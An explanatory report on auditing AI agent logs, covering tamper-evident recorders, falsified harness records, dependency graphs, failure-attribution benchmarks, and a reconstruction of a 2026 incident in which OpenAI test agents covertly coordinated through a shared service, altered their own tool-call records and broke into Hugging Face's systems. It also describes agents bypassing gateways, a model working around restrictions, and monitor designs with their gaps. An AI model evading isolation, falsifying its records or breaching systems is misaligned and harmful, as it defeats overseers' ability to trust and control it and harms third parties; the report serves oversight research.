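Each event records the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any safety rules, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the information the agent used, the versions of its software and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit logging it. It handles events as follows:

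1. It converts the event to a fixed format, computes a hash of the content, and stores the content separately.
2. It adds a short record with this hash and a counter to a hash chain.
3. After every 100 events in the tested setup, it builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains.
4. It joins the root *M*ₜ of batch *t* to the value for the previous batch and hashes them together: *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).
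5. It writes *R*ₜ to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that neither company controls.

The tree lets an auditor check one event without seeing the others. In a batch of 100, the auditor needs the event's record and seven hashes from the tree to recompute the root. A company can therefore prove what it recorded about a disputed deletion without disclosing the agent's other 99 actions. The company still has to keep the records themselves, because the blockchain stores only the hashes.

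When several tools run at once, a single writer puts their events in one order and gives each the next number, much as Claude Code's counter does. The recorder can optionally tag these events as concurrent, which shows that their numbers reflect the order of recording, not cause and effect. Without the tag, a reader can't distinguish a backup that began after the deletion from one that ran at the same time. The chain prevents anyone from secretly changing the recorded order later, but that order may still differ from the order in which the actions took effect.

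### Overhead and detection

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the recorder's layers one at a time and measured time and storage on simulated runs of 10,000 events. To test detection, they altered a log of the same length at ten positions, including the last two.

| Configuration | Median time per event (µs) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
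| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. The paper describes the added overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. The added time is negligible compared with a model call that takes seconds. Roughly one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction.

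Blockchain fees depend mainly on the network. With batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate fees of $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to about 100 seconds of unprotected events. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cheaper network's fee to $22.95.

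The hash chain alone missed changes to the final event, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught them, but the test log's length was an exact multiple of 100, so the final event already belonged to a closed batch. In a live log, up to 99 of the latest events may not yet be in a closed batch.

A fork is a second history that shares its beginning with the original and has valid hashes throughout. The fork column matters most in a dispute, because a competent forger would recompute the later hashes after changing an entry, which the edits in the test did not do. Only the blockchain copy exposed the forks. Each detection test was run once, with planned attacks, so the results mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

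Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder has no entry in the log. A missing batch breaks the link between its neighbors, but an event that someone suppresses before its batch closes leaves no trace. To make bypassing harder, they suggest running the recorder's gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running.

Such a bypass can happen without an attacker. When Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent programs and left their built-in tools on, the models used those tools for sensitive actions and never called the gateway. A hash chain that records only the gateway's decisions would still pass verification, even though those actions are missing from it.

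### Why a valid chain can't prove completeness

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no signature or hash chain can close this gap if the audited party chooses which entries to submit. Zhao compares two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company in March. The agent's log contains three emails, the firm has proof of approval for each, and all the hashes and signatures are valid.

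The claim is true if the agent sent only those three emails, but false if it also sent a fourth without approval and didn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who sees only this log has to call the claim undecidable.

Depositing the latest hash with an outside party doesn't expose an email that the logger never recorded, because the hash covers the same three entries whether or not the email was sent. Sequence numbers don't expose it either. The logger assigns a number only when it writes an entry, so an unlogged email leaves no gap.

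The proof assumes that the missing email would leave no trace in any independent record. If all outgoing mail passes through a gateway run by another team, the gateway's log would show four emails and expose the discrepancy. Financial auditors similarly compare a company's books with confirmations from third parties. The gateway's log may not identify who sent the fourth email, though, because in Zhao's example a person could have used the agent's account.

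The firm's claim is easier to refute than to support. A single email that the agent certainly sent would refute it if a complete log of approvals had no matching entry. Supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every email, including any the agent didn't log.

### A harness that falsified its own record

Zhao cites an experiment that tested both kinds of record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified aider, an open-source programming agent, so that its harness falsified the record during the run and computed a hash chain over the falsified record. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model hadn't written, claiming that the model had rerun all the tests and that they had passed.

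The chain verified in all 28 runs. This had to happen, because the harness computed the hashes from what it wrote, true or not.

The researchers also kept a log outside the harness. A proxy copied all messages between the harness and the model, and another program recorded which processes started and which files changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record, treating text found only in the log as an omission and text found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. The comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, and flagged none of 28 unaltered aider records.

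This was the easiest of their tests, since they knew in advance what was false. A stronger test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also detected 109 of another 115 altered records, which were in five formats. False alarms were harder to avoid there because harnesses legitimately write some text themselves. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions defined beforehand, and one after the researchers added more exceptions.

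The outside log also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a programming agent used in research, accepts only one tool call per step. When GPT-5.5 requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also discarded some calls with arguments it didn't accept. Its saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread over 19 of 28 runs. An overseer searching these records for repeated requests would miss every rejected attempt.

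Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the fewest false alarms of the three models tested as readers, recognized 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, recognized 37% of altered records. But few operators have a second record to compare. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

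### What an outside log can miss

An outside log covers only what passes through its recording points. The harness doesn't send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy never receives it. In one run, "FAILED" was changed to "PASSED" in that output, and the comparison missed it because the process log had only the program's exit code, not its text. The comparison also skips prompts in the harness's record, because no independent writer can confirm them.

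A harness can give false results to the model as well as the auditor. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so the proxy copied the false result. Eleven of these runs had a failing result to change, and the exit code exposed the change in all 11. Dai and colleagues therefore record processes as well as messages.

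They also gave a model the comparison rules and had it try to add 100 fabrications without being detected. The original check missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record, because it tested only whether the sentence appeared in the outside log. A stricter version that let each logged sentence match only once caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from cline, another programming agent.

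The original check would probably also miss a swap of two genuine tool calls, because it tests whether each piece of text is present, not where it appears. The experiments didn't include this kind of change. The outside log numbers its own entries, so another program could compare their order with the order in the record.

Whoever controls the outside log can falsify it too. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and these copies matched the outside log exactly. They cover only messages to and from the model, so they can't confirm what a tool did to a database.

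### Article 12 and the IETF drafts

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Zhao, a 2026 amendment applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

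Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. The general duty that Zhao quotes also doesn't include sequence numbers or any other method of ordering events. Technical standards may add more detailed requirements. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

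The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, publishes proposals as Internet-Drafts, which are not themselves standards. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe one that defines an audit format for agents, with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. Another draft, AI Identity Management System, belongs to an IETF working group and was still a work in progress in September 2026. It requires tamper-evident audit records only from software that follows the draft, and it creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could prove that nobody had altered the entry for an email, but it would not show who received the email.

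## LEDGER: turning a session log into a graph a reviewer can check

Even a complete and unaltered log can be hard to review, because a result may depend on a much earlier step and the order of the entries doesn't show which one. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a prototype that turns a session log into a graph linking each of the agent's claims to the actions, files and tests behind it.

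### Six steps, three of which matter

Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a customer database, and the agent takes six steps.

| Step | Action | Result | Needed for the final claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the records in the database | 48,210 | Yes |
| 2 | List the backup folder | `old.bak`, from last week | No |
| 3 | Back up the database | `new.bak` | Yes |
| 4 | Check the free disk space | 61% free | No |
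| 5 | Look up the next scheduled backup | Sunday | No |
| 6 | Count the records in `new.bak` | 48,210 | Yes |

The agent then claims that the new backup contains all 48,210 records. This claim depends on steps 1, 3 and 6, but the entry just before step 6 is unrelated to the claim. A person can work this out in a minute when there are six steps, but in a log of 600 they would have to search for the earlier count and the command that made the file. A span tree wouldn't help, because all six calls have the same parent.

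Suppose step 6 counted the records in `old.bak` by mistake and got the same number because the company had gained no customers since last week. The log would differ from the good one by only one file name. In a graph, the new backup would have no link to any check, so a reviewer who started from the claim would find the gap.

### How LEDGER builds the graph

LEDGER runs beside an unmodified agent. The prototype works with Codex, but any agent that offers similar transcripts and hooks would do.

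1. Hooks record when a session starts, when the user sends a prompt, when a tool call begins and ends, when the agent asks for permission, and when it stops.
2. The hooks also copy the transcript. LEDGER relies on the final copy for the full account, because hooks can miss some tool calls.
3. A program divides the transcript into records of messages, calls, results and other events, each with a pointer to the original line. It lists lines it doesn't recognize instead of dropping them.
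4. A language model groups the records into units of work, such as a command and its output. It also gives files, tables, plots and other inspectable objects their own nodes.
5. The model groups these units into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, checking it and reporting a conclusion.
6. The model draws links of six kinds between the nodes.

| Link | Meaning | In the backup example |
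|---|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context | The user's request frames the backup |
| Uses | An action takes something as input | Step 6 uses `new.bak` |
| Produces | An action creates or changes something | Step 3 produces `new.bak` |
| Informs | A result shapes a later plan or action | The folder list may have shaped the choice of file name |
| Checked by | A later step tests a result | Step 6 checks `new.bak` |
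| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim | The two counts support the claim |

The first three steps follow fixed rules. The links and groups depend on the model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. For example, the model identifies files from the text of commands and their output. If a script writes a file whose name appears in neither, the graph will probably lack it.

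When a link is missing, the reviewer has to go back to the log, which takes time. A false "supports" link is more dangerous, because the reviewer may accept the claim and stop looking. LEDGER's dashboard lets reviewers open the original records behind every node and the model calls that built the graph, but checking every link against the log is the work the graph was supposed to save them.

### Two demonstrations and no measurements

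Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned a file of hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing, so it changed the script and ran it again. The graph linked the final claim to the report, tables and plot, and from there to the failed run and the repair.

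In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, that finds a shortest path through a list of points in a given order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent's closing message reports one passing test run, but the graph shows two stages of work and which test covered which behavior.

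These examples show what a reviewer could look up, but the study didn't measure whether LEDGER helps. The study had no group of reviewers, no comparison with an ordinary log, and no figures for link accuracy or review time. Both sessions ended successfully, so they don't show whether a reviewer would catch a false claim. Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether LEDGER produces the same graph when it processes a session twice.

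### Recovering dependencies from an existing log

AgentTrails, which Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AGENTTRAILS*, needs no hooks and works from logs that already exist. Its graph contains tool calls and the data that passed between them. Let *K*(*e*ⱼ) be the names that identify an output *e*ⱼ of call *j*, such as a file name or web address, and let *R*ᵢ be the names in the arguments of call *i*. AgentTrails links the output to the later call if

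*K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*.

The two sets must share a name, and the output must come first. In the backup example, `new.bak` links step 3 to step 6. If the agent had counted the records in `old.bak` instead, the link would come from step 2, where that name first appeared.

Names alone can be ambiguous, though. If an agent writes `new.bak` twice, the name matches both versions, and the graph may link the later count to the wrong one. Version numbers would resolve this, but few logs contain them.

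AgentTrails also looks for weaker signs of a dependency, such as a value or a column title that appears in one call's output and a later call's arguments. It stores these matches as candidate dependencies. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and a program rejects any that refer to nonexistent nodes or link steps backward in time. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a reviewer knows how far to trust each link. Kim and colleagues list a similar feature among the improvements LEDGER still needs.

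To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs. They call the preliminary results promising but give no figure.

### Comparing runs with different call orders

Two runs of the same task can call tools in different orders, repeat calls or take detours, so a line-by-line comparison of their logs is of little use. AgentTrails compares the role of each call instead. It describes a call by features such as its tool, the form of its input and output, its neighbors in the graph and the data it ultimately came from. The similarity of two calls is

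*S* = Σ *w*ₘ*s*ₘ,

where *s*ₘ is their similarity in feature *m*, from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*ₘ add up to 1. AgentTrails merges similar calls into one node and records which runs each node and link came from.

Wu and colleagues applied this to three runs of a gene-analysis task. The best-scoring run went directly from loading the data to the final analysis, while the other two made extra calls outside that path. A developer could check those extra calls for ones to remove.

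This kind of comparison can hide faults in the order of effects. A backup and a deletion don't use each other's output, so no data link connects them. A run that deletes a database before backing it up could therefore look the same in the merged graph as a run that backs it up first.

### How often models find the faulty step

Researchers have tested language models as reviewers of failed runs more than they have tested people. *TRAIL*, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, is one of the two 2025 benchmarks usually used as a starting point. It contains 148 long traces in which people marked the errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

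The other benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems on research and web tasks. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give its definition of the decisive error. Let Δᵢ be 1 if correcting step *i* would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. The decisive step is then

*i*\* = min{*i* : Δᵢ = 1},

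the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Experts identified it by judgment, without rerunning the agents.

Later studies cover newer models and other kinds of runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the 126 Who&When runs in which software had assembled the team of agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced Traverse, a benchmark of programming, terminal and biology tasks. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs of three agent systems.

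| Failed runs | Reviewer | Exact step named (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 automatically assembled teams | GPT-5.5, one prompt | 45.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| The same 126 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, one prompt | 45.2–50.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| The same 126 | GPT-4o with error tracing | 50.0 | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-designed team | GPT-4o with error tracing | 32.8 | Liao and colleagues |
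| Traverse, 306 programming runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Traverse, 541 terminal runs | GPT-5.5 | 32.3 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Traverse, 38 biology runs | GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | Rahman and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Agent that searches the full trace | 30.3 | Chen and colleagues |

In Zhao and colleagues' test, choosing a step at random succeeds 11.9% of the time on the 126 runs, so the models clearly use information in the log. They still miss the decisive step in about half of these runs, and more often in most of the longer ones. The high score in biology comes from only 38 runs, and biology runs in Traverse average ten steps, compared with 28 for programming. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to length, but their preprint still has a placeholder where it should show the effect of length within each kind of task.

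The task is difficult because the mistakes in a failed run form a chain. In Traverse's programming runs, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those after a wrong step. A reviewer therefore finds a cluster of bad steps and has to pick the one that started it. According to *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), many of GPT-5.1's wrong answers named a later step in the same chain of errors.

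### Why some misses aren't mistakes

The benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checking agent lets it pass at step 6. Who&When's formula selects step 4, because correcting it would have saved the run. TraceElephant selects step 6, because until then the system could still have recovered. A model whose answer is sensible under one definition can be marked wrong under the other.

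Some runs have no single faulty step. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs and left these out of their analysis of first mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that keeps several expert judgments for each run.

A reviewer may not need the exact step. On Traverse's programming runs, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. A trained ranking method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) included the decisive step in a list of three for 74.6% of test runs from automatically assembled teams. On runs of the hand-designed team, which average 52 turns, a list of five included it about half the time. A reviewer can use such a list to decide where to start reading, but can't safely ignore the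 rest of the run.

### What improved the results

A fuller log helped most in TraceElephant. With only the agents' outputs, the reviewing model identified the right step in 17% of runs. When it also had the input to each model call and a description of the system, it succeeded in 30%. Removing only the inputs lowered the result to 19%, because the log then doesn't show what information an agent had when it acted. In these tests, the reviewing model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it scored 26.1% with the full log.

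Replaying the run from a suspected step with a changed input raised the score from 30.3% to 33.3%, a difference of six or seven runs. An overseer can replay a run this way only if the tools and data still exist in their earlier state.

Tracing dependencies also seems to help. *FALAT* (2026) searches along them and identified the right step in 46.0% of runs by automatically assembled teams, compared with 38.8% for the best model working alone. On runs of the hand-designed team, the figures were 29.1% and 18.9%. Liao and colleagues trace errors backward from the failure and search separately for loops. When they removed the loop search, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the automatically assembled teams but barely changed on the other runs.

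None of this directly tests graphs like LEDGER's. Zhao and colleagues point out that no benchmark for locating errors yet has logs that record the dependencies, so researchers have to assume them. Newer models with a simple prompt also do about as well on the 126 runs as GPT-4o does with Liao and colleagues' elaborate method, so tracing may help newer models less.

Once a reviewer has found a suspicious step, reading only that step's record can help them classify the error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that first chose the agent and the step, then classified the type of error. The program got all three right in 77.5% of cases when it classified the error from that step's record alone, and in 69.3% when it used the whole trace.

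### What an agent did and why it did it

Suppose an agent checks the disk, finds it 95% full, deletes `old.bak` and writes, "I deleted the old backup because the disk was almost full." A reliable log shows that the agent ran the check, got that result and then issued the deletion, but not that the result caused the deletion. The model might have deleted the file even if the disk had been mostly empty, and then produced a plausible reason.

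In Lamport's terms, the check happened before the deletion, so the check could have influenced the deletion. LEDGER's "informs" link is the stronger claim that one result did shape a later action. The model that adds the link has only the transcript to work from, and the transcript may include the agent's own explanation. If that explanation is false, the link can be based on it and still look like evidence. Kim and colleagues cite research on misleading explanations as a reason to inspect actions, files and tests as well as the agent's explanations.

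An overseer can test an agent's stated reason by replaying the run with a different input. If the disk check now returns "20% full" and the agent still deletes the file just as often over many attempts, the full disk probably wasn't why it deleted the file. TraceElephant's replayable runs allow such experiments, which require the exact input to each model call. Chen and colleagues consider that input more important for diagnosis than the model's written reasoning.

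A true explanation of why an agent acted may not justify the action. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a deletion without being evidence that the deletion was right. Likewise, a full disk may have prompted the agent to delete the backup, but it doesn't show that the user allowed the deletion.

The transcript may also contain no warning. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, most of which destroyed files or data, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In 97% of the cases, the agent acknowledged no risk, so a reviewer who searched the agents' explanations for signs of danger would have missed nearly all of them.

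## Reconstructing what about 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

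The investigators had to work out how more than a thousand sessions fitted together, whereas a tool like LEDGER helps a reviewer with one session. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their joint findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also released. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

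### The records and how complete they were

The investigators worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the part of the shared service where the agents had left most of their messages. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once the fragments were reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second set was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the models' reasoning.

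At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that contributed in other ways. To measure how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They found the transcripts for three of 15 messages about the break-in. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

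For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They again sampled 100 messages, and traced 93 to the exact tool call and six more to a likely agent. They could not trace the remaining one. METR concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone doesn't quite guarantee that figure, because with one untraced message in 100, the 95% confidence interval allows for up to about 5% from other agents.

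The transcripts were also incomplete. When an agent's computing environment reset, the agent lost its memory of recent work and the transcript lost the record of it, but the messages the agent had sent stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from one such agent, whose later reasoning mentioned messages it did not remember sending. An overseer with only that transcript would have had little sign of the missing work.

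In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had interfered with their own tool calls, so the recorded command or output didn't match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, however, wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This could be consistent with the false transcripts if the logging software accurately copied an output that was already false, as in Dai and colleagues' test with altered results.

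### Reading the transcripts with a model

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole collection twelve times, each time for a different kind of behavior. They then read selected passages themselves. The figure of 700 participants comes from one of these searches, so it depends on the model's classification.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One analysis for a draft graph missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked the altered tool calls. The model also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries made some malicious acts look milder. About 5% of the agents in the break-in ran on the same model, and METR could not rule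 out that it had misled the investigators.

### Estimating when each action took place

A transcript lists one agent's actions in order, but these transcripts had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of the run. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where a tool's output happened to include the current time, and estimated the times in between. If entry *a* took place at time *t*ₐ and entry *b* at time *t*_b, then entry *k* between them gets the time

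*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ)(*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

If entry 100 took place at 14:00 and entry 200 at 15:00, the formula puts entry 150 at 14:30. But if the agent spent the first 50 minutes waiting for one slow program, entry 150 took place at about 14:55.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so this test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of these with the formula, and those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

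This is enough for an hour-by-hour history, but not to determine the order of two actions a minute apart in different transcripts. For example, at least three agents seem to have altered tool calls before the agent whose method spread to the others. METR gives inaccurate times as one possible explanation. Another alteration appeared to precede the message board, which the investigators consider an error.

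### How messages join separate sessions

OpenAI had set up the agents as unrelated runs, so they shared no trace. In each agent's trace, messages to and from other agents appeared as permitted requests to a service that stored software packages. Someone reading one trace at a time could see that an agent read and wrote messages, but not what the group did with them.

The messages supply the missing links, because each message was sent before it was received, whatever the clocks show. Here is an invented example with three agents, each with its own transcript.

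| Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| A1: backs up the database | B1: reads A's message | C1: looks for a free server and finds none |
| A2: posts "backup finished" | B2: deletes the database | C2: reads B's message |
| | B3: posts "server is free" | C3: installs a program on the server |

A's message links A2 to B1, and B's message links B3 to C2. Together with the order inside each transcript, this gives a single chain:

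A1 → A2 → B1 → B2 → B3 → C2 → C3.

The backup therefore happened before the installation, even though A and C never exchanged a message. The links don't show whether C1 came before or after anything A or B did, so an overseer would need reliable times to place it. The links can also reveal a bad time estimate. If the estimates put B1 before A2, at least one of them is wrong.

Without B's transcript, the chain would break in the middle, but the board would still contain B's message, which would show that a transcript was missing. The investigators tested for completeness by starting from the messages, because a search that starts from the available transcripts can't show that others are missing.

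To match messages on a large scale, the investigators divided the transcripts into portions and had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each portion. This produced about 110,000 messages, more than the board contained, partly because the model included posts that had failed. A failed post creates no link, since nobody could receive it. The investigators also counted a message as read only if the agent did something with it, whereas happened-before requires only that the agent received it. The stricter test comes closer to measuring influence, but it relies on the model's judgment.

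The joined history showed that the agents divided up work. One agent gave its notes to a second agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent assigned work to others, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received an assignment from the second agent, directly or through others.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It described the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models, as one would expect if the logged actions didn't show which run they came from. According to Fortune (2026), an employee who helped write the company's account concluded that the agent had been exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". But it is hard to attribute one motive to 700 agents. The investigators had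 a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it tagged 97 as interested in how OpenAI would score their tests and 25 as acting on an assignment. The model could give an agent several motives, and the investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

### What the investigators could not determine

A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which one or why.

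The investigators also couldn't be certain that the message board was intact. Agents had gained administrative control of the service by July 19, before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The transcripts contained only failed attempts to edit or delete messages, but the investigators had no transcripts from those last days. OpenAI estimates that the copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through that service. Some agents also exchanged files elsewhere, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

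The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behavior and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some details from the joint report, such as the number of resets and the size of the agents' budgets. METR states that nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that include the causes in training, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

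### From the first warning to the published account

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders trace the activity to a test in which agents exchange messages; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| July 5 | Responders investigate an outage that agents had caused |
| July 8 | Agents start the main message board |
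| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |
| July 29 | The outside investigators begin work |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents seven days after it ended, and the detailed accounts appeared 44 days after it ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the victim had detected the intrusion in the week of July 13, but neither company knew then that both were investigating the same event.

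Shared values in the two companies' records established the connection. OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. These values linked the records as a common trace identifier would have, but only after people at the two companies compared their findings.

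Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the earlier missed signals. The June 27 alert is the most instructive because responders found the improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize the significance of the messages in early July. Better logs would not have been enough unless someone understood that contact between supposedly isolated agents was a reason to stop the test.

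### Monitoring a sequence of actions during a run

On July 20, the day it connected its agents with the break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post argues that controls which judge one action at a time are insufficient for models built for long tasks, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. After one such model worked around restrictions during internal use, OpenAI paused access to it and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. Unlike the order checker Agent-C, such a monitor can react to sequences that no rule covers, but it can't guarantee catching every violation.

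OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI classified all the missed ones as low in severity. The post contains no figures and names no outside evaluator. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did no harm, but a reviewer who rated actions by their possible effect might have rated it as more severe. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

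After the break-in, OpenAI tried a different safeguard on some of the agents' runs. A second model reviews individual tool calls that need special permission. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The runs all came from the incident, so the tests didn't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

A monitor that read one session at a time might well have found the message board, since many agents described it openly in their reasoning, but it could not have shown how many agents were involved. To find that out, an operator would also have to watch the shared service, for example by checking for unrelated runs that read each other's entries.

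### Delay, cost and privacy

Long runs give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly pauses a harmless run in one out of every 1,000 checks, and the checks are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a run with 1,000 checks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the user is asleep, the agent may wait until morning. OpenAI made its first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. An operator could pause the agent only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, and send other alarms to a reviewer while the agent keeps working. This reduces the delay, but a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps may get further before anyone stops it.

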